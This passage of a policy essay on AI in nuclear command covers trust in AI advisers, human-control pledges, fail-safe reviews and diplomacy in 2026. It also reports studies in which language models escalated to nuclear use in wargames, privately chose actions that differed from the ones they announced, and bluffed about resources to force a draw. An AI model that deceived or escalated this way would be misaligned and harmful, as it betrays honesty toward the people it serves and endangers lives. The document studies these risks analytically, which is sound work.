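The description of the adviser had a small effect. Describing the adviser as extensively tested raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points for both human and AI advisers, while harder rounds raised it by about four points.

Some of this reliance was sensible, since the switching rate includes people who corrected a mistake. Respondents had also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to think an adviser might be more accurate.

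### Future officers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to see whether military users behave differently. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country sample who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed their answers after 14 per cent of recommendations and the public after 23 per cent.

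A separate breakdown gives lower rates for both groups. Cadets switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Neither group responded significantly differently to human and machine advisers.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated than the public's. They think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. Skill could also explain it. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, and in the nine-country study people who did better in practice switched their answers less. The cadets also knew more about AI and took part three years after the public did.

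Trusting an adviser more because it is described as extensively tested makes sense only if that description predicts accuracy. In this experiment it didn't, because the researchers randomised the accuracy of every kind of adviser. People who sensibly trust tested systems more can therefore be misled by exaggerated claims about testing. Officers in nuclear command would depend heavily on such claims, since they cannot test a warning system on a real attack.

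In the easier rounds, the cadets could check the advice against a picture, but a president who hears that satellites have detected 200 missiles has no picture of his own to check. The experiments also had no penalty resembling the consequences of a mistaken launch. Fear of those consequences might make a leader either more careful or more eager for a person or machine to tell him what to do.

### Trust over time

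Horowitz expects trust in a military technology to change as people gain experience with it. Early on, people are more enthusiastic about the technology than its performance justifies, and users become less likely to look for errors. As the technology improves, they may trust it less than it deserves, which he calls a trust gap. The goal is calibration, which means that users' expectations match what the technology can do.

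Distrust of AI advice can be dangerous in nuclear warning. If software correctly identifies radar tracks as debris but officers do not believe it, they may report an attack that is not happening.

In the earlier article by Horowitz and Kahn, the cycle ends with users becoming overconfident again, though in a more stable way, because the mature technology works so well. For nuclear warning, this outcome seems at least as likely as calibration. People learn how far to trust a machine by seeing when it is right and when it is wrong. A watch officer may see several false alarms in his career but will probably never see a real attack, so he cannot learn from experience how often the software would miss one.

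### Language models as leaders

The aircraft experiments tested advice about a single picture, but a language model could advise on a whole crisis. Researchers have begun to study how these models behave in simulated crises.

Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, cites RAND's 2020 wargame report on autonomous systems to warn that short decision times, biased algorithms and overconfidence in AI recommendations could compound misperceptions and make escalation more likely. Jensen and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had language models run fictional nations. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

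In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 nuclear crisis games, totaling 329 turns, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a fictional nuclear superpower, and both sides moved simultaneously. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent did not know that this was an accident.

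Nine games had no explicit deadline, and twelve did. The results below exclude the three games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between games without a deadline and games with one. On a scale where 1,000 is strategic nuclear war, the median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900. Testing it only in open-ended crises would have made it look much more restrained than it was. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

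The deadlines also differ from the few minutes a leader has after a warning. They fixed the end of the game, so the opponent could not respond to a strike on the final turn. The students in Friedman and Oprea's sixty-second games also stopped cooperating near the end, when little time was left for punishment.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games. However, he counts every action from a certain rung of the ladder upward, and some of the higher rungs are threats of strategic attack, so a model that jumped straight to such a threat would apparently count as having used nuclear weapons. Models reached strategic nuclear war only three times, all in games with deadlines. Gemini chose it once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the program escalated a less extreme choice.

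The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes. No language model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. In Powell's models, the option to give way helps keep a crisis stable, but it cannot do so if neither side ever takes it.

The rules may explain part of this. Every game produced a winner, even when it reached strategic nuclear war, so a model that was about to lose gave up little by striking. In the earlier table of losses, this means a very low *a*, the loss from attacking an enemy that was waiting. The prompts also encouraged boldness. One described a leader as unpredictable, and another told a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

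### Language models as advisers

Jensen and colleagues put models in the more realistic position of advising a state. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concerned escalation. In those 76, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the state and adding sentences about the danger it faced. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

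Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation responses. Threats were far more common, and the combined rate of nuclear threats and nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both developed in China. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, so they cannot tell whether these rates are unusually high.

These rates are much lower than Payne's 95 per cent, partly because his figure is a share of whole games and these are shares of single answers. A game of 15 turns contains 30 decisions, and a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use at each one would give about a 45 per cent chance of at least one use per game. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so at least for that model the rest of the gap probably comes from the setting. A model that has to win a contest may choose differently from one that has to give advice once.

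The advice was also inconsistent. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers used a setting that lets answers vary and shuffled the options each time, so a more tightly controlled system might be more consistent. But a leader who sees only one recommendation would not know that asking again might produce a very different one.

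A model that answers consistently can still recommend using nuclear weapons. Of the models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview most often gave the same answer in all five runs. It also had the highest rate of recommending no escalation and the highest rate of recommending nuclear use.

Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the recommendations to North Korea and 10 per cent of those to the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this gap bias, because nuclear doctrines differ. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect than changing the state. It raised the nuclear share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT and GLM, and did not significantly change it for the other five models.

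The list of options also affected the advice. In a small follow-up, models could answer "none of the above" and propose something else. They did so in 12 of 64 responses about escalation and 14 of 24 about arms control. Their proposals mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, and all 14 on arms control called for conditional cooperation. A staff that asked a model to choose from a fixed list would not see these proposals.

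### A launch that nobody sees

A rule about timing can determine whether deterrence can work in a simulation. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 language models play 54 matches of a two-player strategy game. A player can win by destroying the enemy's base with tanks or a nuclear bomb. Launching the bomb requires a finished silo, enough uranium and knowledge of the enemy base's location. The launch stays secret until the end of the turn, when the bomb destroys the base. If both players launch in the same turn, both lose.

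A nuclear launch decided 46 of the 54 matches, and in all 46 only the winner launched. No loser learned of the launch in time to answer it, so a loser could have fired back only by happening to launch in the same turn. Ricci therefore describes the pattern as largely mechanical. It doesn't show that the models ignored the danger of retaliation or that the losers were unwilling to retaliate. In the terms used earlier, the rules set π, the defender's chance of launching in time after a warning, to zero, and they gave the defender no way to ride out the attack.

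The same models could behave very differently under a rule that let a defender with a bomb ready see an incoming attack and answer it with probability π. A win in Ricci's game earns 3 points, a draw 1, and defeat or mutual destruction 0, so the attacker's average score from launching would be 3(1 − π). If π exceeded two thirds, a certain draw would be worth more than an attack, and models that try to maximise their score should become more cautious.

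Even then, the defender would score 0 whether or not it retaliated, so the attacker might still doubt that it would. To reproduce nuclear deterrence, a game needs rules about what each side can see and when it can respond, and it must give the defender some reason to retaliate.

Ricci added an early-warning signal to the latest version of the game, but only two matches used that version. The signal works only if a player can see an enemy silo at the time, and it never went off. Its effect on whether models retaliate or hold back is therefore unknown. The sample has other weaknesses, including uneven pairings and rules that changed between versions.

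In one match, a threat led to a draw instead of a launch deciding the outcome. DeepSeek V4 Pro announced that it had the 25 units of uranium needed for a bomb and offered GLM 5.2 a draw as the alternative to defeat. GLM, which had only 11 units, accepted. DeepSeek actually had 24, so Ricci's only case of a message deterring an opponent depended partly on a bluff. The same secrecy that prevented a timely response in the other matches made the bluff possible.

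### Predicting an enemy's reaction

Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants AI to predict how an adversary would respond but rejects giving it the authority to decide. For example, if the United States carried out a conventional strike on a Chinese naval base on Hainan, a model might forecast a 68 per cent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 per cent chance of no response and a 12 per cent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam or Hawaii. Commanders would treat this forecast as one input among several. Peters argues that if AI can predict such reactions better than people can, it would be irresponsible not to use it.

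It is hard to establish whether AI can make reliable forecasts in a crisis. To check that events given a 12 per cent chance happen about 12 per cent of the time, analysts would need dozens of comparable crises, and there have not been enough. Payne could compare forecasts with moves because his crises were simulated. In games without deadlines, the models' forecasts missed by an average of 85 to 149 points on the escalation ladder. Forecasts could also fail badly as a deadline approached. In one game, Claude had a commanding lead near the end and predicted that GPT-5.2 would go no further than a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2, which had earlier shown restraint, made a strategic nuclear threat when it was about to lose, and won.

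A forecast also depends on assumptions about what the adversary means by its actions. Zatsepina argues that Russia and Western states understand deterrence differently. Russian doctrine treats "strategic deterrence" as a continuous effort, in peace and war, to influence an opponent through military and non-military measures. In her account, it relies more than Western deterrence on coercive signals, deliberate ambiguity and early escalation. Software built around one side's understanding could misread the other's signals even if it worked as designed.

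Suppose Russia disperses its missile launchers before every attack, but also disperses them as a warning in half of the crises in which it does not intend to attack. An analyst who sees a dispersal should then double the estimated odds of an attack, which raises a probability of 2 per cent to about 4. If American software assumed that Russia dispersed its launchers in only one in 20 of the crises without an attack, it would multiply the odds by 20 and report a probability of 29 per cent. Even with perfect sensors, the software would make this error because of its assumption about Russian behaviour.

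Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. There is some evidence that language models draw on ideas about national doctrine. In the small follow-up by Jensen and colleagues, a quarter of the responses that advised China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent, who found that some models were much less likely to advise a nuclear strike when they reasoned in Japanese rather than English.

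Human analysts also bring national assumptions. But two analysts can disagree in front of a leader, who then knows that the evidence can be read in more than one way. If every office used the same model, its assumption about Russia could appear in several reports, and the leader might mistake the repetition for independent agreement.

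## Rules and designs that keep time for a decision

A leader who suspects that several reports repeat the same mistake needs time to find out. Governments can preserve that time by promising that people will keep control of nuclear decisions, or by changing the warning system and the forces so that a leader can wait more safely. But slowing retaliation may weaken deterrence, and the enemy will not be less afraid because of a measure he cannot observe.

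### What governments have promised

In 2022 France, Britain and the United States pledged human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Biden administration made almost the same promise in its Nuclear Posture Review that October, using the phrase human "in the loop". The administration also endorsed similar language at a 2024 military AI summit in South Korea, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. The association's director quotes several later statements in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026).

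| Statement | What people are to control |
|---|---|
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing the decision |
| US Congress, 2024 | Execution of the president's decision |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia, May 2026 | A "decisive role" in the nuclear field, with oversight by the top leadership |
| United States, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |

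These promises cover different parts of the response. Software that sent an unchecked warning straight to a president would break the 2022 pledge but not the understanding between Biden and Xi. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, describes that understanding as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions, and suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states. The words Kimball quotes are weaker than that description, because they allow AI advice to influence the decision. Russia's wording might even permit Perimeter, since according to Blair the general staff has to activate it.

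Most of these promises are also easy to withdraw. In 2023 the US State Department included the commitment to human control in a draft declaration on military AI, then left it out of the published version. For this reason, Kimball considers national policies and executive orders inadequate and wants legislation and international agreements.

A human-control pledge preserves the time a leader already has to decide, because it bars designers from removing the leader to speed up the response, but it doesn't add any time. The pledge weakens deterrence only slightly if the state has secure forces and deputies who would survive an attack, but a state that fears decapitation would be giving up a possible backup. Other countries also have to trust that the state is keeping its pledge. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that states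 may have no means of verifying human control over each other's nuclear weapons.

### What "in the loop" leaves open

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) found little clarity about what governments mean by "human control", "human in the loop" or "human on the loop". In common usage, a system with a human in the loop cannot act until someone approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless someone stops it.

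Whether a system needs a person's approval or only their supervision matters most when time runs out. Suppose a person has two minutes to judge an alarm, and false alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to explain, as in the model by Barrett and colleagues. About 56 per cent of false alarms will still be unexplained at the deadline. A government could claim human control over either system, but if the person has not answered by then, the one that needs approval does nothing and the one that is only supervised goes ahead.

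Governments also have not specified which actions must involve a person. Su and colleagues write that the meaning of NC3 varies between countries. In China it refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, whereas the American definition covers the infrastructure for monitoring, planning, making decisions and directing forces. The two governments could therefore agree to the same wording about NC3 but apply it to different equipment.

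A more useful pledge would set a minimum time for human review and require the system to do nothing if nobody answers. However, an enemy who knew the minimum was ten minutes could attack with submarine-launched missiles that arrive in seven. This hardly matters to a state that can absorb an attack and still retaliate, but it is a serious problem for a state that can't, which will probably prefer a vague promise.

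### The General Assembly's resolution

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command. The Assembly urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that command systems containing AI remain under human control and oversight, and that they "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The policies should also explain how the state puts this principle into practice, which most of the pledges leave out.

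Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution, and that the stated reason was vague language that could restrict military development. The article gives no vote count and does not separate votes against from abstentions. It also calls the resolution a prohibition, though the quoted text only urges states to act, so its account of the vote should be read with caution.

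If the report is right, governments that had promised human control declined to support a text calling for much the same thing. Their objection has some merit, because "command, control and communications systems" that "integrate" AI could include a program that predicts when a radio will need repair, and a government might not want to publish a policy on that. But governments could address this by defining the terms, and their own pledges are no more precise.

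Speaking for India at a UN disarmament meeting in October 2026, member of parliament Manish Tewari said that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). He also said India was ready to turn its no-first-use policy into a multilateral legal arrangement.

### Separate paths and a limited role for AI

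Engineers can fill some of the gaps the pledges leave. Giving each sensor its own classifier does not weaken deterrence as long as the force can wait for a second check, but officers also need access to the separate readings. Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, imagine an American sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. He used to check warnings against the raw sensor data, but he can no longer access that data because of new machine-learning tools.

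One cautious design would let AI flag a warning as doubtful but never issue one. Suppose an older system sounds an alarm in a crisis, which puts the probability of an attack at 91 per cent, as in the earlier example. A separate AI program flags 90 per cent of false alarms and 2 per cent of true ones. If it flags this alarm, the probability of an attack falls to 18 per cent, well below the critical probability of 75 per cent at which the leader in the example would launch.

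If the program does not flag the alarm, the probability of a real attack rises to 99 per cent, so the tool can also make a leader more willing to launch. If the program could cancel alarms by itself, it would discard 2 per cent of real attacks, raising the share missed from 1 to 3 per cent. An officer should therefore see both the alarm and the flag.

People also tend to give useful software new tasks. More than 60 specialists discussed this problem in Washington in February 2026, at a meeting summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The policy options drawn from the meeting include favouring lower-risk uses, such as maintenance and finding weaknesses in cyber defences, and preventing those tools from gradually being used for more sensitive decisions. Another option is a special testing regime that measures how people and software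 perform together.

Specialists disagree about whether AI should help plan for nuclear war. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists planning, along with predictive maintenance, among the areas where AI could improve efficiency. Kimball would ban AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans and from revising them once a nuclear war has begun. Planning happens in peacetime, when staff have months to check the results, but revising targets during a war has to be done under a deadline. A rule could reasonably allow AI to help with peacetime planning and forbid it from revising targets during a war.

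Kimball also wants "firebreaks", automatic barriers that stop any action leading to nuclear use unless a person approves it. For example, engineers would physically disconnect warning algorithms from the launch system. Pravda.Ru describes a similar proposal, in which data could reach command centres only through one-way links with human operators. These barriers would make it much harder for faulty software to launch a missile, but a one-way link would still carry a false warning to the president. Other governments could not confirm from satellite images that the barriers existed.

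### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of how well a nuclear system is protected against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams argues for reviews that cover AI. Past reviewers could assume that equipment behaved largely as its designers intended and that engineers could test it adequately. She argues that both assumptions may fail for AI, and that AI developers and nuclear operators don't understand each other's work well enough for either group to find the weak points alone.

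A review can protect decision time by finding problems such as a software update that has removed a human check. It does not have to slow retaliation, and a government can order one without an agreement with its enemies.

Software changes faster than reviewers work. If engineers update a program every three months and reviewers return every four years, the reviewers examine one version in 16. A government could require a smaller review before each update. Shanahan also argues that no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis. He considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, and sees this as a strong case for precaution. A review that finds some faults cannot establish that no others exist.

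An opponent will not see the review's results either, since a list of weaknesses would help him attack. He might still learn that the review took place, and he benefits if it prevents a mistaken launch against him.

### Deciding under attack

American forces have had an option to launch under attack since 1979, when planners feared that thousands of Soviet missiles could destroy the Minuteman silos and the command posts. According to Falcone and colleagues, the Minuteman missiles had to be able to leave within 30 minutes of a reliable warning. Planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch, which left 25 for detection, assessment, communication and the president's decision.

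James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, proposed an alternative called "decide under attack". The president responds to a warning by ordering a delayed strike, which he cancels if the warning proves false. If the attack is real and kills him or cuts him off, the forces carry out the order. This differs from automatic retaliation because a person makes a decision after the warning. Like Perimeter, though, it lets a leader wait without fearing that his death will prevent a response.

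Suppose a president has four minutes to decide and launches half the time if the alarm is still unexplained. If false alarms take an average of 3.5 minutes to explain, he would launch after 16 per cent of them. Now suppose he instead responds to every alarm by ordering a strike with a half-hour delay. Officers would explain practically all the false alarms in that time, so the danger would be almost entirely that they failed to cancel the strike. If cancellation failed once in 1,000 attempts, one false alarm in 1,000 would lead to a launch.

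Falcone and colleagues concede that an adversary might fake a convincing warning on several systems, provoke the delayed order and then disrupt communications so that the president could not cancel it. If such an attack made cancellation fail one time in five, the delayed order would be more dangerous in this example than launching under attack. They reply that because the warning is false, no warheads would have destroyed the alternative means of communication, and the president could use them throughout the delay. Requiring the forces to confirm nuclear explosions before they fire would add protection.

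Missiles in silos might also be destroyed during the delay. Falcone and colleagues cite simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of Minuteman missiles would probably survive a first strike. They add that the United States would have fewer targets to hit, because many Russian silos would be empty. These points answer this objection for the United States, but not for a state that would have only 15 of its 100 warheads left.

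They also argue that the delayed order strengthens deterrence against an enemy who combines a real attack with cyber operations to confuse the president. Today, such an enemy may hope that a president unsure of the warning will do nothing. But the enemy cannot verify the change, and a president with a delayed option could still launch immediately unless the government also altered the missiles or the launch procedure.

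### De-alerting and the race to re-alert

De-alerting means altering nuclear forces so that nobody can launch them quickly, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Ford (2010) quotes advocates who want launch preparation to take hours, days or even months. At the end of the Cold War, American crews could reportedly launch about 90 per cent of the Minuteman force within three minutes of receiving a valid order.

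This measure adds more time than any other and does the most to prevent a launch on a false alarm. It also rules out launching silo missiles before they are hit. In the earlier example, it would cut the large state's expected retaliation from 820 warheads to 640 and the small state's from 57.5 to 15, so the small state would probably refuse it.

Critics object that de-alerting moves the danger to the moment in a crisis when one side puts its missiles back on alert. Suppose each of two states needs 24 hours to prepare its missiles, and one starts six hours before the other notices and does the same. The first would be able to launch its force six hours before the second. Fear of falling behind could make both begin early, and each would then see the other preparing.

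Advocates can reply that this race would take hours, giving leaders time to talk, while a warning of missiles in flight allows only minutes. The reply is convincing if both states keep submarines ready at sea, because a six-hour lead in silo missiles would not disarm the other side, but it is much weaker if the states de-alert everything. Ford points out that most of the thousands of warheads the United States and Russia stood down in 1991 belonged to forces that neither side thought it still needed. Both also kept powerful missile forces on alert, so those steps give little guidance on having no weapons ready at all.

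How easily de-alerting can be verified depends on the method. Inspectors could confirm that a missile has no warhead, but a software setting that delays a launch would be hard to inspect and quick to reverse. De-alerting also faces a political obstacle. A senior UN official called it a "stepping stone" to disarmament, and Ford argues that this connection makes nuclear officials doubt whether advocates mean de-alerting to be compatible with deterrence.

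### Making it safe to wait

Ford's own proposal leaves the missiles ready to launch but reduces the leader's reasons for launching them early. He distinguishes the ability to launch on warning from a policy of doing so. He would make command, communications and intelligence more likely to survive an attack, so that riding it out became a credible choice, and would keep improving missile defences.

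A command system that can survive an attack protects decision time without slowing retaliation, so it reduces the risk of a mistaken launch while weakening deterrence very little. It takes money and years to build. An opponent may also suspect that a government preparing its command posts to survive a nuclear war intends to start one. Arming submarines with weapons unsuited to destroying silos eases part of that fear, but any command network useful for retaliation is also useful for a first strike.

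Missile defence is a more doubtful way to gain time. A defence that can stop a few missiles lets a leader wait after a report of a small attack, because he risks less if the report is true. But an opponent with a small force may then have to rely on launching on warning, as in the earlier example, which would leave its leaders less time to decide. In January 2025 President Trump announced a large expansion of American defences, called the Golden Dome.

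### Telling the other side what is happening

Some measures save time by explaining an event before anyone has to assess it. Under a launch notification agreement, states tell each other in advance about certain missile tests and space launches. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* proposes such an agreement between the United States, Russia and China. Russia already has one with each of the other two, and China voluntarily gave notice of its Pacific missile tests in 2024 and 2026.

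Notices have to reach the people watching the sensors, which did not happen in Russia in 1995. The United States and Russia have nuclear risk reduction centres that operate around the clock, and the council suggests that China set up its own. On 11 September 2001, the United States used its centre to assure Moscow that heightened American defences were not aimed at Russia. An attacker could send a false notice to disguise a first strike, so officers would still have to track the announced missile. But notices hardly weaken deterrence, and recipients can check each one against what happens.

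A limit on weapons ready for use would be more ambitious. The council mentions a limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the figure in the expired New START treaty between the United States and Russia. It warns that a voluntary limit could become unstable without formal verification. Kimball instead proposes freezing the number of launchers, which satellites could monitor more easily. Neither limit alone would give a leader more time to decide, because the remaining missiles could all stay on alert.

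In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls for military officials to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations, and for independent audits. Su and colleagues suggest that governments start by identifying which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising. A state could share such a list without revealing its code. But reports alone would be weak evidence, because a government could omit the systems that worry its rivals most.

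### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

Formal nuclear diplomacy made little progress in 2026. New START expired in February. SpaceWar reported that a senior American official then called talks among the five permanent members of the UN Security Council the next logical step, while China rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia. In May, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which obliges the five recognised nuclear-weapon states to pursue disarmament, ended without consensus for the third time in a row. Kimball says those five states removed every passage that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations.

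Talks on AI moved faster. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If a software fault caused alarming military activity, a channel for incidents could let one government quickly tell the other what had happened, though the other would still have to decide whether to believe it.

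The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included the agreement.

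TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. Moving missile launchers or switching on radars might not count as a "major" operation under the arrangement, yet these precautions could start the exchange of alarms that software might speed up.

Trump, Xi and Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen, repeating that nobody can win a nuclear war and promising a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no arms-control negotiations. China has long argued that the two larger nuclear powers must cut their arsenals first. It has not ruled out bilateral talks on risk reduction, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear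 Disarmament Monitor*, but it suspended an earlier round with the United States over American arms sales to Taiwan.

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have been consulting privately on strategic stability and the risks of AI, according to Pravda.Ru, which cites the Arms Control Association. Private talks make it easier to discuss secret systems but exclude other countries from writing the rules. On 4 December, a UN conference of the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reported.

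Specialists are now trying to make the pledges more concrete. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), in the November issue of *Arms Control Today*, argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Such agreements might include the firebreaks, reports and audits that Kimball proposed in the magazine in September. The November issue also includes a feature on reducing the risks of integrating AI into nuclear operations.

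*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that an agreement on AI could remain relevant for years because armed forces absorb new technology slowly. This answers the common objection that AI changes too fast for any agreement to last. Companies developed much of the technology, so some of the standards for testing it are public, and governments could refer to them without revealing secret programmes. The argument about slow adoption is persuasive for nuclear command systems that need certification, but less so for a commercial language model that an intelligence analyst can start using the day it appears.
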